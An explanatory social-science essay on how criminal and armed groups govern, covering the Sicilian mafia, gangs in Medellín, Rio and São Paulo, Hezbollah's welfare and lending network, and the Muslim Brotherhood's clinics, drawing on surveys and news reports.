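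Elected politicians had a reason to tolerate the mafia. Gambetta argues that a democratic government is tempted to come to terms with anyone who can deliver large numbers of votes. A candidate who accepted a mafioso's help had little reason to give his district honest police and courts, which would have made the mafioso less useful to everyone else. Just as the guarantor in the horse market gained from distrust between buyers and sellers, a mafioso with friends on the town council could gain from distrust of the state. Between 2001 and 2014, the Italian authorities put 43 Sicilian municipalities under outside administration because of the mafia's involvement in local government and public contracts.

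### What separates protection from extortion

Other countries have had similar conditions. Buonanno and colleagues tested their argument only in Sicily, but suggest it may also apply to Russia, where a mafia emerged after the Soviet Union dissolved. *From Wild West to the Godfather* groups Russian gangs with the Sicilian mafia and the Japanese yakuza as "coalitions of enforcers" that arise where the state protects property badly. Acemoglu and colleagues see a resemblance between the Sicilian mafia and the drug gangs of Mexico, Colombia and Central America, which also seem to have partly filled the gap left by a weak state.

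A weak state helps explain why such groups appear, but not whether the people who pay them get anything in return. That depends partly on whether the group has a secure monopoly. A gang that shares a town with a rival can't promise much safety, because the rival may attack its customers. The convicted members of the Brotherhood of Favara came from two factions fighting over the market for protecting sulphur. A gang with no rivals can keep its promises more easily, but its customers have nobody else to turn to if it raises the price, as the guard in the lemon groves did.

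Planning for the long term also has mixed effects. Like Olson's stationary bandit, a guarantor who expects to be in the horse market next year has reason to limit what he takes and to vouch only for sound horses. But a guarantor who plans to stay for decades also has time to profit from keeping people distrustful. The Sicilian mafia has lasted for more than a century, and the expectation of lasting does not seem to have made it treat people much better.

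Local recruits know whom to watch. Buonanno and colleagues note that Sicily's early mafiosi were effective guards because they were well informed about both the likely victims and the likely thieves. They also knew who had money and what he was most afraid of losing. The local militias of eastern Congo may have cared about the people they ruled, but Sicily's rural guards were also local men, and they shot at peasants in local squares. Local knowledge helps residents only if the men who have it care about them or have to answer to them.

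Protection is most clearly extortion when the protector harms people who refuse to pay. The coachman in Naples could buy a horse without the camorrista, though he risked getting a bad one. But one Sicilian complained that when farmers in the province of Trapani refused the mafia's demands at the end of the nineteenth century, it stole their draught animals or burned their harvest. Dr Galati, who owned a lemon grove just outside Palermo, wrote in 1872 that a "man of honor" was using increasing violence to force him to sell it.

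The same test could apply to a Mexican lime grower who pays a cartel. If he stopped paying and thieves with no connection to the cartel robbed him, he had been buying protection. If the cartel's own men burned his trees, the payments had been extortion. They might have been both, since the men who threaten him may also keep other thieves out.

Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who studied Sicily in the 1870s, thought that people living under the mafia often could not tell whether they were paying for a service or being extorted. A victim who paid to avoid the mafiosi's hostility might also gain their friendship and their help against his competitors, and so become their partner without deciding to.

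Researchers may also find few refusals to study because some of the people most opposed to the mafia leave. Gambetta argues that emigration from southern Italy strengthened the mafia by removing people who disliked it, so a larger share of those who stayed had learned to live with it. If everybody in a town pays without complaint, the people who would have refused may already have left.

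## Why do gangs govern in cities where the state is strong?

Sicilian mafiosi found customers among people who could not rely on the courts or the police. Scholars have usually explained gang rule in modern cities the same way. Residents want thieves punished and quarrels settled, and where the government does this badly, a gang can do it for a fee. If this explanation is right, gangs should govern less as the state adds police stations and courts.

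Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, doesn't fit this view well. It collects plenty of tax and has about as many police officers per resident as Los Angeles. Yet almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood has a gang, and most of the gangs do at least some governing.

### Gang rule across Latin America

*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) measures gang rule in 18 countries using the 2020 Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country. Interviewers asked respondents whether gangs, drug groups or other armed groups were present where they lived and, if so, what those groups did. Uribe and colleagues counted respondents as living under gang rule if they said that the groups imposed order, or that they controlled robberies and improved security. They did not count respondents who mentioned only extortion or violence.

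By this measure, 14% of respondents lived with criminal governance. National figures ranged from 5% to 26%, with Brazil the highest. If the samples represent each country's population, the total is between 77 and 101 million people. When Uribe and colleagues reweighted the samples to match census data, the estimate fell to between 67 and 90 million.

The survey's wording makes these numbers less certain. The question covered "your municipality or neighborhood", so someone on a quiet street in a big city might have said yes because of a gang across town. Uribe and colleagues think most people answered about their own neighbourhood. About four in five people in these countries live in cities, nearly all of which have gangs somewhere, but only a little over half of respondents reported any. In Colombia, a 2023 survey question specifically about the neighbourhood found gang rule in 15% of answers,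 compared with 9% for the country in the Latinobarómetro, so the vaguer question may have missed some gang rule.

People can also live near a gang that governs without having to obey it. A gang may ban robbery around its drug corner but leave an accountant across the street alone. In the Colombian survey, 14% of respondents said they had to submit to a criminal group's rules, slightly fewer than the share who saw a gang keeping order.

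Uribe and colleagues then asked where gangs govern. People who reported a gang nearby had less confidence in the government than other people and were more likely to think the police corrupt, which fits the vacuum explanation. But among people with a gang nearby, those whose gang governed were more satisfied with the state than those whose gang did not.

People's opinions might mislead, since someone who is happy with the local gang may also be happy with local government. So Uribe and colleagues also counted the police stations, military bases, schools, hospitals and post offices per head in each district. Gang rule was more common in districts with more of these facilities per head. This link is less secure than the link with opinions, because it sometimes lost statistical significance when they left out Colombia and Venezuela, where the presence of rebels may have distorted the answers.

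This correlation could have several causes. Economic growth could attract both the state and gangs, because a busy commercial district gives the government more to tax and a drug gang more customers. Gangs might also make it easier for the state to work in a neighbourhood. In the Brazilian city of João Pessoa, according to *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance*, a prison gang called Okaida took over a violent favela and banned crimes against social-service staff, who then felt safe enough to resume their visits. This explains the presence of social workers better than that of police stations, which gangs don't want nearby. Uribe and colleagues think the most convincing explanation is that the state's presence gives gangs a reason to govern, though they accept that their survey cannot prove it. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Medellín.

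### What gang members in Medellín said

Lessing and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups in Medellín, about half of them in prison. In 2019 they also surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. The city has more than 350 neighbourhood gangs, known as *combos*. A typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members, controls a few blocks and makes most of its money by selling cocaine and marijuana there.

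The survey asked how often the state and the combo responded to 17 common problems, from noise to robbery. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34, but the combo scored higher in 31% of neighbourhoods. People found the state more responsive to noisy neighbours and the combo more responsive to unpaid debts. They also found the combo easier to reach. Apart from the police, few city officials work outside office hours, and many contract staff are off from December to January. A combo can also do things officials cannot, such as throwing an abusive husband out of the neighbourhood. But some combos openly decide disputes in favour of whoever hired them, and residents have few ways to object.

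Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The typical household that pays gives about $1 a week and the typical business about $2, or roughly 3% of its profits, compared with about 6% for city taxes. Around half of respondents expected threats or assault if they refused to pay, which would make the fee extortion. The others thought the combo would just stop protecting them.

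Several leaders told Lessing and colleagues that they governed less for the fees than to keep the police away from their drug sales. A street fight brings a patrol, which scares off buyers and may end in a bribe or a seizure. A murder is worse, because it brings specialised units from outside the neighbourhood that are harder to bribe or intimidate. One member, whose headquarters stood opposite a police station, said that "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us". Leaders also expected grateful residents to warn them of raids and hide them.

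Suppose a police patrol costs a gang $200 in lost drug sales, and breaking up a fight before anyone calls the police costs it $50. If the nearest station is far away and only one call in ten brings a patrol, a fight costs the gang $20 on average, so it does better to ignore fights. If a new station opens nearby and half of all calls bring a patrol, the average rises to $100, and the gang starts keeping order. A gang that would lose only $40 to a patrol would still ignore fights.

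Lessing and colleagues' model weighs this incentive against the one in the vacuum explanation. The state takes customers from the gang, and it takes more when their services are more alike, a similarity the model measures with γ. The state also threatens the gang's drug profits and other illegal income, π. λ measures how much more an extra bit of order protects that income when the state is more present. If governing has diminishing returns, gangs govern more as the state grows when λπ is larger than γ, and less when it is smaller.

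In the simplest version of the model, λ is positive only where the gang governs more than the state. This helps explain why combos rarely govern rich districts, where the state is so dominant that a little more gang order would protect very little. The condition fits the survey less well, because the state scored higher than the combos in most neighbourhoods, although the survey scores and the model's quantities are in different units.

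### The borders of 1987

Gang leaders may flatter themselves or misjudge their own motives, so Lessing and colleagues looked for a test that did not depend on what the leaders said. In 1987 Medellín's council divided the city's six large districts into 16 smaller ones, called *comunas*. Police stations and the city offices that settle disputes serve only their own comuna. Neighbouring blocks that had shared a station could therefore end up with different ones, and one block's new station might be much farther away. Residents could still use any school or clinic in the city.

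Lessing and colleagues paired blocks within 300 metres of the new borders, one on each side, and left out borders that followed rivers or ridges. In the median pair, the change in distance to state offices differed by about 400 metres between the two blocks. This difference mattered more over time, because police officers per resident more than doubled between 1983 and 2017 and the city's security budget grew about twentyfold. The combos hardly governed in 1987 and began to do so mainly in the 2000s, when the city's crime bosses turned from exporting drugs to selling them locally.

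Residents of blocks 400 metres closer to the state reported about 23% more gang rule and rated the combo 17% easier to reach. If gangs were filling a gap left by the state, these blocks should have had less gang rule. Their residents also reported about 11% more help from the state, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The effect was strongest where gangs had the most drug income to protect. Lessing and colleagues used older data, such as distance from wealthy neighbourhoods, to predict which blocks would later be near big drug markets. Gangs responded strongly to the state on those blocks and hardly at all on blocks far from the likely markets. The economy grew faster near the state offices, but not by enough to explain the difference.

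Nobody has block-by-block data on Medellín's gangs before 1987, so Lessing and colleagues could not check that the paired blocks started with similar gangs. The blocks did match on 15 of 17 other characteristics, and there was no effect at imaginary borders drawn elsewhere.

A bigger limitation is that the same combo often controls both blocks in a pair, so the study mainly shows where a gang puts its effort within its own territory. A combo could produce the whole 23% gap by moving its men towards the police station, without governing any more overall. The wider pattern across Latin America suggests that this shift isn't the whole explanation, but it can't establish the cause.

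The leaders were apparently wrong to expect gratitude for governing. On average, residents of blocks where the border change increased gang rule did not see the combo as more legitimate, judging by questions about trust, fairness and satisfaction. Near the likely drug markets, being closer to the state meant more gang rule but lower legitimacy for both the combo and the state, while far from those markets legitimacy rose for both. Residents told interviewers how much they disliked the drug corners and the people who came to them. Keeping order may have limited the damage that drug sales did to a combo's reputation, or the leaders may have overrated how much people liked them. Either way, they had another reason to govern, because a quiet street gives the police less reason to come.

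El Salvador fits this account too. Its gangs have almost no local drug trade to protect, and Lessing and colleagues cite research showing that the gangs provided little order and made no effort to win residents over.

### Drug factions and militias in Rio de Janeiro

Some of Rio's gangs sell drugs and others mostly don't, but both kinds govern. The largest of the drug gangs, or factions, is Comando Vermelho (Red Command). It began in the 1970s in an island prison where Brazil's military dictatorship held political prisoners together with bank robbers. O Dia's *Conheça as principais facções criminosas do Rio de Janeiro* (2026) describes how the robbers learned about organisation and legal rights from the political prisoners. In the 1980s the group took over drug sales in the favelas, where it set strict rules of conduct and tried to win over the residents.

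Lessing's *Hiding in Plain Sight* contrasts Rio's drug factions with the city's militias, citing work by Desmond Arias and Nicholas Barnes. The militias typically taxed residents and stayed out of retail drug sales. The factions typically sold drugs instead of taxing residents, and mainly required them to keep quiet when the police came. Arias and Barnes found that the drug gangs respond to the state's presence by governing more, often for the same reasons that Medellín's gang leaders gave.

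That reasoning does not apply to the militias, which have much less drug income to protect and less to fear from raids because so many of their members are police. José Ricardo Bandeira, head of an institute of forensic and police science, told O Dia for *Rio em disputa* (2026) that police operations used to concentrate on areas held by drug traffickers and seldom touched militia areas.

Militias make their money directly from governing. They grew in the 2000s and claimed to bring peace to areas that traffickers had held. Gazeta's *Estudo aponta que milícias dominam 57% da área do Rio* quotes the researcher Daniel Hirata, who says they charge extortionate fees for water, electricity, cooking gas, cable television, transport and security. They also seize land and build on it illegally. In 2019 one such building collapsed in Muzema, in the west of the city, and killed 24 people.

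The militias suggest that gangs may also be able to govern in a strong state because they have allies within it. A combo in Medellín maintains order to keep the police away, while a militia can use its members' police connections to protect a business in gas or housing. Criminal groups can also offer politicians something in return for protection. Uribe and colleagues note that some governing groups deliver residents' votes to candidates. They also cite a study of Rio which found that deals between officials and criminals led to extra police in areas that the officials' criminal allies governed. Across the region, though, people thought the police were less corrupt where gangs governed than where gangs were present but did not govern, so such deals are probably not the usual explanation.

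Gangs can also lose their political protection. Bandeira attributes the militias' recent decline to the loss of their political backing and to the state's public prosecutors, who are independent of the government and stepped up their investigations during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The difference between factions and militias has narrowed since Lessing described it. Comando Vermelho now charges for protection and internet access, often over networks it installed itself, and it may also charge for water and electricity. Drug traffickers have also moved into gas, cigarettes and informal transport after seeing what the militias earned from them. A favela resident may therefore pay for much the same things whichever group is in charge.

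### Who controls how much of Rio?

Recent maps of Rio disagree about which group is strongest, partly because they measure different things. One comes from Fluminense Federal University's research group GENI and Instituto Fogo Cruzado, which tracks gun violence. In 2024, according to O Povo's *Estudo mostra que 4 milhões de pessoas estão sob domínio armado* (2025), armed groups controlled areas with 29.7% of greater Rio's population and had partial or occasional influence over another 5.3%, about 4 million people in total. Militias held the most land, 49.4% of the area under armed groups, but Comando Vermelho controlled the most people, about 1.6 million.

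The state government published its own count for the first time in 2026. Its public security institute found 1,530 territories with criminal groups in 2025, home to 32.2% of the state's population, as dnoticias.pt reported in *Quase 1/3 da população do Rio de Janeiro vive em áreas* (2026). Nearly 3 million people lived in Comando Vermelho territories and about 917,000 in militia territories.

The researchers' map shows an area as controlled only if a group extracts money there, imposes rules and backs them with force. The state's count relied on signs such as barricades, armed men and gunfire, so it may include places where a gang is present but governs little. It may also miss some militia areas, because a group with police officers among its members probably has less need of barricades to keep the police out.

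The state had found only 868 such territories in 2019, 662 fewer than six years later. The institute warns that criminal groups may already have held many of the "new" territories in 2019. O Dia's *Um terço da população do RJ vive em áreas dominadas pelo tráfico* (2026) reports that the institute consulted more sources for the later count, and that police used drones to find barricades.

Changes of control in places where the institute knew who was in charge are more informative. Between 2019 and 2025, Comando Vermelho took 39 areas from militias and lost six to them, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Cinco milhões vivem em áreas dominadas por facções e milícias no Rio*. GENI and Fogo Cruzado also report that armed groups now take territory from one another more often, and residents live with more shootings. For almost two decades, groups had mostly expanded into areas that no armed group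 held, which was how militias typically grew.

### Rule from prison in São Paulo

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Command of the Capital), or PCC, began as a prison gang and now governs much of São Paulo's poor outskirts, with few of the barricades and patrols found in Rio. It forbids killings it has not authorised, and juries of imprisoned members settle disputes both inside and outside prison. Police can enter its neighbourhoods whenever they like but do not challenge its authority.

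PCC members obey rules and procedures more than any particular boss. Lessing notes that in many of Rio's favelas, power belongs to a *dono*, or owner, whose decisions people cannot easily question. A PCC jury, by contrast, judges a man's conduct against norms that are supposed to apply to everyone. This probably helps the PCC rule at a distance, since it does not need a feared commander in every place it controls.

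A strong state helps the PCC by putting people in prison. A young drug seller who expects to go to prison eventually has good reason to follow the PCC's rules while he is free, because its members will be waiting for him inside. Each wave of arrests can therefore increase the gang's influence. Lessing notes that the PCC has kept its hold on the outskirts for twenty years "despite (or because of)" a steadily rising incarceration rate.

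The PCC spread from the prisons to the outskirts in the early 2000s, and around the same time São Paulo's murder rate fell from 66 to under 10 per 100,000 people. Uribe and colleagues credit the gang with contributing to the fall. We can't tell from the timing alone how much it contributed, but a ban on unauthorised killings, enforced among the people most likely to kill each other, could plausibly have saved many lives.

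Officials benefit from this order even if they have no contact with the gang. Lessing argues that they gain from drug trafficking only if somebody bribes them, but a governor benefits from a lower murder rate and a guard benefits from a quieter prison no matter who is responsible. This may be one reason governments with the means to fight gang rule have let it last so long. The officials' interest in order also gives gangs bargaining power, because a group that can hold down murders can also let them rise before an election.

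## How did Hezbollah's welfare network become a parallel state?

Gangs in Medellín and São Paulo keep order but mostly leave schools and hospitals to the government. Hezbollah, an armed movement and political party rooted in Lebanon's Shia Muslim community, runs its own schools and hospitals. It also rebuilds bombed houses, supports the families of its dead fighters and lends money through an association called al-Qard al-Hassan. Hezbollah controls these organizations, and they do much of a state's work for part of the population, which makes them a parallel state.

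Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded Hezbollah in 1982, the year Israel invaded Lebanon, when civil war had left the Lebanese government unable to do much for its citizens. Al-Qard al-Hassan, part of Hezbollah's welfare network, began at about the same time, and the government has licensed it as a non-profit association since 1987. Hezbollah also has a 13-member bloc in parliament, according to Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* (2026).

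### What the network provides, and to whom

Hezbollah's building organisation, Jihad al-Binaa, repairs homes after wars. Its Islamic Health Authority runs clinics and ambulances, and its Martyrs' Foundation supports the families of dead fighters. Hezbollah also has its own schools, the al-Mahdi schools. The AFP explainer *القرض الحسن مؤسسة مالية مرتبطة بحزب الله تستهدفها ضربات إسرائيلية وعقوبات أميركية*, published by Swissinfo, credits the wider network with making Hezbollah more popular among Shia.

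Much of the money comes from Iran. The US Treasury, which enforces sanctions on both, estimates that Iran sent Hezbollah $1 billion in the first ten months of 2025. Iran has never acknowledged paying. This money makes Hezbollah less dependent on its supporters for income, so Olson's explanation for why a bandit serves residents applies only weakly. Hezbollah still needs other things from its supporters, such as recruits, votes and places to hide.

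Hezbollah doesn't demand these openly. Its latest plan gives housing aid only to families that have lost the use of their home and have no second one. Borrowers need gold or some other guarantee. The families of dead fighters qualify because of that loss. But Abdallah Qasir, a senior Hezbollah official, told Iran's Mehr news agency that the party had worked since its beginnings to support and strengthen its popular base (Saad, in *حزب الله يتحدى الضغوط الأمريكية واللبنانية بمواصلة دعم بيئته الحاضنة*).

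In *Compassionate Communalism* (2014), the political scientist Melani Cammett argues that Lebanon's sectarian parties help people from other sects when they seek national power through elections and already dominate their own community. A party that needs people to fight or protest concentrates its help on its most committed supporters. Hezbollah wants both votes and fighters, and its services fit this pattern fairly well. Fighters' families get lasting support, while outsiders can get loans, which cost Hezbollah less because borrowers pay them back.

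Shawn Flanigan's *Nonprofit Service Provision by Insurgent Organizations* (2008) compares Hezbollah with the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Both groups used charitable services to gain acceptance among civilians. Hezbollah built its own organisations, while the Tigers relied more on directing the work of other organisations, and the Sri Lankan government kept paying for many schools and hospitals in Tiger territory. Hezbollah therefore gets clearer credit for its services, but it also gets the blame when it runs out of money.

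### Borrowing against gold

A typical borrower takes her gold jewellery to a branch of al-Qard al-Hassan, which keeps it as collateral and gives her a small loan. The loan is interest-free because Islam prohibits interest. She repays it in instalments and then gets the jewellery back. If she stops paying, the lender can sell the jewellery, so it doesn't need to know her credit history or take her to court.

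Amnesty International's *Lebanon* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 people who had used the lender. One woman had borrowed for more than 27 years to pay her children's school fees, repaying about $50 a month. Another borrowed her cousin's necklace in 2023 and pawned it to buy a $250 motor for her sewing machine, her household's only source of income.

These loans became much more valuable after Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019. Banks stopped lending and refused to let people withdraw their savings in full. A family with $20,000 in the bank might not be able to withdraw enough for a term's school fees, but if it owned gold bracelets, it could still borrow against them. According to AFP, al-Qard al-Hassan claimed to have made 212,000 loans worth $553 million in 2020 and 2021, an average of about $2,600 each.

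Estimates of the lender's total size are less reliable. *How Does Hezbollah Re-Engineers Its Financial Arm?*, from the US government-funded broadcaster Alhurra, gives unofficial figures of up to 100,000 depositors and 200,000 borrowers, with $500 million in small loans a year. That loan total is nearly twice the yearly average the lender claimed for 2020 and 2021.

Some borrowers were not Shia. A 29-year-old woman from a middle-class Christian area pawned three broken gold chains in 2023, after years of assuming she couldn't use the lender. A Sunni man from Sidon preferred it to other lenders because it charged no interest. The daughter of a long-standing customer told Amnesty International that "we have never lost anything with them, unlike with the banks".

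The lender also became harder to close as it grew, because it held its customers' gold. A government that shut it down would have to return the jewellery, protect the depositors and find someone else willing to make small loans. Even borrowers who dislike Hezbollah would have reason to oppose a sudden closure.

### War, late payments and a ban

Hezbollah went to war with Israel in 2023 in support of Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza. In October 2024, the Israeli military said it had targeted nearly 30 al-Qard al-Hassan sites. After a ceasefire that November, Hezbollah announced $77 million in cash for 233,500 registered families and said Iran had provided most of it, according to The Media Line's *Lebanon's Hezbollah Promises $77 Million Payout to Those Affected by War*. The cash came to about $330 per family. Hezbollah also promised people who had lost their main homes $8,000,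 plus a year's rent of $6,000 in Beirut or $4,000 elsewhere.

Hezbollah did not keep up the payments. Assad's fall in Syria in December 2024 had cut its direct supply line from Iran. In June 2025, al-Qard al-Hassan froze payments to people affected by the war, according to L'Orient Today's *Al-Qard al-Hassan resumes housing aid payments for three months* (2026).

A month later, Lebanon's central bank told licensed financial institutions to stop dealing with the lender. The freeze came before this ban, so the ban can't explain it. The ban also didn't close the lender, because the central bank does not supervise charities. The finance ministry told Alhurra that action was up to the interior ministry and the government.

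Hezbollah responded by changing the form of its loans. A man who went to borrow against his gold received invoices from a company called Joud. One invoice showed Joud buying his gold, and another showed it selling the gold back to him in instalments. He still got cash at once and could recover his gold over time, but the invoices showed no loan. The United States imposed sanctions on Joud in February 2026.

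Rent payments resumed that month, but for only three months. Money for repairs, furniture and earlier rent remained frozen. Residents told the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that earlier payments had been uneven (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hezbollah's Installment Payments for Shelter Reveal Depth of Financial Crisis*). One had received $2,000 for four months and another $3,000 for six. Both got $500 a month, the promised Beirut rate, so the problem for these two may have been how many months Hezbollah covered. A woman who had fled the south said families now cared more about finding somewhere to live than about politics.

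On 2 March 2026, Hezbollah attacked Israel after a US-Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By 10 March, Israel's military said it had struck around 30 branches of the lender al-Qard al-Hassan, which it accused of financing terrorism. Amnesty International called for the strikes to be investigated as war crimes, arguing that financial links to an armed group do not make a building a lawful target. L'Orient Today (2026) counted at least 12 branches destroyed in the first days and reported that the lender could no longer operate publicly.

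In July, Hezbollah reportedly tried to open a new branch near Tyre, in southern Lebanon, but backed down when residents objected, apparently because they feared it would bring another air strike. The account comes from *'A ticking time bomb'* (Ben Ari, 2026), an article on an Israeli news site that relies on Lebanese reports, some from a website hostile to Hezbollah. If the report is accurate, even people who wanted loans could have refused the branch because living near it had become dangerous.

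Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, warned in May that "people will take to the streets" if the government closed the lender. The government has moved slowly. On 1 October 2026, the interior minister confirmed that the justice minister had sent the case to the state's top prosecutor, and said he would wait for the outcome before acting (Libnanews' *Al Qard Al Hassan before the court* (2026)). The central bank has moved faster against banks it does supervise, revoking the local licence of Bank Saderat Iran, which the US Treasury had regarded as a possible channel for money to Hezbollah, according to UA.News' *Lebanon's central bank revokes Bank Saderat Iran's license*.

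### The plan to pay $14,000 per household

On 13 October 2026, Hezbollah announced its first aid programme of the new war. *Hezbollah outlines financial aid plan for Lebanese with destroyed homes* (Gebeily and Bassam, 2026) reports that families in Beirut and its southern suburbs whose main homes are destroyed or uninhabitable are to receive $8,000 for furniture and $6,000 for rent. Families elsewhere are to receive $12,000 in total because their rent allowance is lower. These are the same rates as in 2024, but Hezbollah now plans to pay in four instalments over a year. It did not disclose where the money came from or how many families it could help, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah announces aid for displaced in Lebanon, despite pressures* (2026).

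A week earlier, two people with direct knowledge of the transfer had told Reuters that Iran had sent Hezbollah $200 million for the displaced (Bassam and Gebeily, 2026, *Exclusive-Lebanon's Hezbollah gets $200 million from Iran to help displaced, sources say*). The US State Department, which wants to cut off Hezbollah's funding, denied this and said the money "is not there". The Times of Israel's version of the report, *Hezbollah got $200 million from Iran to help displaced Lebanese, sources say*, adds that the people who moved the money charged a 20% fee, which one source called four times the usual rate.

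The sources said Hezbollah would first pay $3,000 per family, giving priority to about 50,000 families whose villages were destroyed or out of reach. That first instalment would cost $150 million, which $200 million would cover, but paying those families in full would cost between $600 million and $700 million.

The pro-Hezbollah newspaper al-Akhbar later claimed that the plan had about $600 million in funding (Naharnet's *Hezbollah earmarked $600M for aiding displaced, not $200M* (2026)). Paying 50,000 families at the lower rate would cost the same amount, so the figure may be an estimate of the plan's cost rather than money in hand. Al-Akhbar also reported that Lebanon's central bank governor had told the Americans that no financial channel in the country had recorded transfers of this size. Cash carried across the border would not appear in those records.

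Hezbollah had at least some money. On 2 November it announced that it had begun paying the first instalment in the southern region of Nabatieh, describing the payments as "loyalty to the owners of the destroyed homes" (Arab News' *Hezbollah announces aid to Lebanese displaced by war with Israel*).

The state's help is much smaller. In November, the social affairs ministry and the UN refugee agency announced that 2,700 families would get $280 a month in rent aid for six months, or $1,680 each (Libnanews' *Moved*). They will choose families based on need, including income, debts, illness and whether the family can return home. Lebanon's two recent wars damaged or destroyed more than 290,000 homes, and Prime Minister Nawaf Salam has said the state cannot afford to rebuild the south.

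### Why supporters have stayed

If people supported Hezbollah because of its services, their support should have fallen when the payments stopped. Hezbollah seems to fear losing support, since it has resumed paying displaced families despite being short of money. But when it had to choose, it prioritized the payments that mattered most for its ability to fight. It kept paying its fighters and the families of those killed in combat while most displaced families received little or nothing.

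Election results can't show whether the missed payments lost Hezbollah votes. In the last parliamentary election, in 2022, Hezbollah and its allies lost their majority (The New Arab's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026)). The allies who lost seats were from other sects, while Hezbollah and Amal, the other main Shia party, kept every seat reserved for Shia. The two parties also did well in the south in the May 2025 municipal elections, but many of their lists ran unopposed, and al-Qard al-Hassan froze its payments only the following month. Parliament then postponed the 2026 election to 2028, citing the war (International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026)), and Hezbollah's members voted for the delay.

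Polling suggests that trust in Hezbollah depends heavily on shared identity. Arab Barometer, a research network that surveys the Arab world, found in early 2024 that most Shia trusted Hezbollah and that few Sunnis, Christians or Druze did. Al-Qard al-Hassan lends to people of all these groups, so a loan evidently doesn't turn everyone into a supporter. But Shia also receive most of Hezbollah's other services, so the poll can't separate the effect of those services from that of identity. Some people in Hezbollah's strongholds may also be afraid to criticise it to an interviewer.

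In November, Hezbollah's news outlet reported that people collecting housing money in the western Bekaa valley said their loyalty did not depend on any payment (Al-Ahed News' *وفاءٌ متبادل وصمود.. أهالي البقاع الغربي يتسلّمون بدلات الإيواء*). They may have meant it, but they were speaking to a Hezbollah reporter while waiting for the party's money. Ben Ari quotes an activist who claims the opposite, that Shia no longer stand behind every decision Hezbollah makes, but this activist opposes the party.

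Lack of alternatives best explains why people use the network. The banks froze everyone's savings, which explains why Christians and Sunnis borrow from it as well as Shia, but not why Shia trust Hezbollah so much more than other Lebanese do. Identity, and fear of Israel in the villages near the border, probably explain more of that difference. Services may still have strengthened Shia trust, but nobody has measured by how much.

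One test would be for the state to offer displaced Shia families as much as Hezbollah does and see whether they still supported the party. The state's rent scheme is too small for that. It has money for 2,700 families and pays little more than half of Hezbollah's monthly rate in Beirut.

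## How do Islamist charities turn welfare into votes?

Hezbollah has an army to protect its schools and hospitals, but the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928, built a large welfare network without one. It registered its clinics and schools with the government. In 2011 and 2012, it won Egypt's first free elections in decades. In 2013, the army overthrew the Brotherhood's president, and the new government began taking over the network.

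### Who used the clinics and who paid

The Brotherhood was already treating patients in the 1940s, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser later closed or took over many of its institutions. It resumed this work in 1977, when Ahmed al-Malt, a doctor and one of its leaders, founded the Islamic Medical Association. Riots had broken out early that year after President Anwar Sadat tried to cut social spending. The political scientist Steven Brooke argues in *Winning Hearts and Votes* that authoritarian rulers often handle an economic crisis by leaving welfare to private providers, and Sadat let Islamic charities grow for this reason. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, depended on them too. *Islamic Groups' Social Service Provision and Attitudinal Change in Egypt* (Brooke 2015) describes a police raid on a Brotherhood hospital in the mid-1990s. A state security official told the administrator that if the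 Brotherhood weren't helping to carry the load, "you all would be in prison right now".

By 2013 the association ran 22 hospitals and seven specialised centres and treated about two million people a year. Patients' fees paid for much of this. According to the association's own accounts, poor patients never made up more than 5% of the total between 2005 and 2011. If someone couldn't pay, the hospital covered the cost from its surplus, or the surgeon gave up part of his fee. A central office rated every hospital and sent in better managers when standards slipped. PBS reports that volunteer doctors also kept costs down, and that Brotherhood clinics had dozens of doctors where a government clinic might have one or two.

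The low share of poor patients fits Janine Clark's findings in *Islam, Charity, and Activism* (2004), a study of Islamic charities in Egypt, Jordan and Yemen. She argues that the middle class ran these charities largely for itself. A clinic brought together doctors, volunteers and patients of similar social standing, and their friendships strengthened the movement more than any recruitment of the poor.

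Other Islamic charities did more for the poor. Al-Gam'iyya al-Shar'iyya, a religious association older than the Brotherhood, relied heavily on donations and had about 3,000 branches. In Brooke's 2014 survey, 12.8% of respondents said they had used its medical facilities, compared with 7.7% for the Brotherhood's.

### Buying votes, earning trust and reaching voters

The clientelist explanation is that a party trades benefits for votes. A party worker might get a family a cheap operation and expect the family's votes in return. Because the ballot is secret, the family could have the operation and still vote for someone else. The party therefore has to watch its voters closely or count on their gratitude.

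This doesn't describe the Brotherhood's hospitals very well, because patients who pay for their own X-rays don't owe anyone a vote. Brooke also found that people didn't have to share the Brotherhood's beliefs or support it to receive its services, though another writer he cites claims that its institutions required pupils' mothers to wear a veil and recite parts of the Quran.

The clinics also had too few patients for a direct trade of care for votes to explain the election result. If 7.7% of adults had used them and just over half of adults voted, patients could have cast only about one vote in seven, even if all of them turned out. The Brotherhood's alliance won more than a third of the party-list vote in 2011–12. The gap is large, though some patients may have hidden their visits from the interviewer and others may have persuaded relatives to vote the same way.

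Brooke's own explanation, in *From Medicine to Mobilization* (2017), is that good service gives a party a reputation for competence and honesty. This matters most when voters know little about the parties or hear contradictory things about them. Someone who has never visited a Brotherhood clinic can still hear from a neighbour that the doctors turn up and don't ask for bribes, and conclude that the same people might run a ministry well.

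Tarek Masoud's *Counting Islam* (2014) gives more weight to religious networks. Many Egyptians wanted the government to do more for the poor, which should have helped the left. But left-wing parties had few ways of reaching these voters, while Islamists could meet them through mosques and religious associations and persuade them that an Islamist government would look after them. Masoud writes, in a passage quoted by Brooke, that such institutions "may create Islamist voters" but "do not create Islamists".

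### A phone call about hospitals

Brooke used a telephone survey in May 2014 to test how hearing about the Brotherhood's medical work affected people's willingness to vote for it. Interviewers read each person a short description of an organisation that ran hospitals and clinics all over Egypt and treated millions of people a year, including the poor. The organisation was named as the Muslim Brotherhood for 1,245 randomly chosen people and as the Ministry of Health for the other 1,238. Everyone then said how likely they were to vote for Brotherhood candidates in the next parliamentary election, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely).

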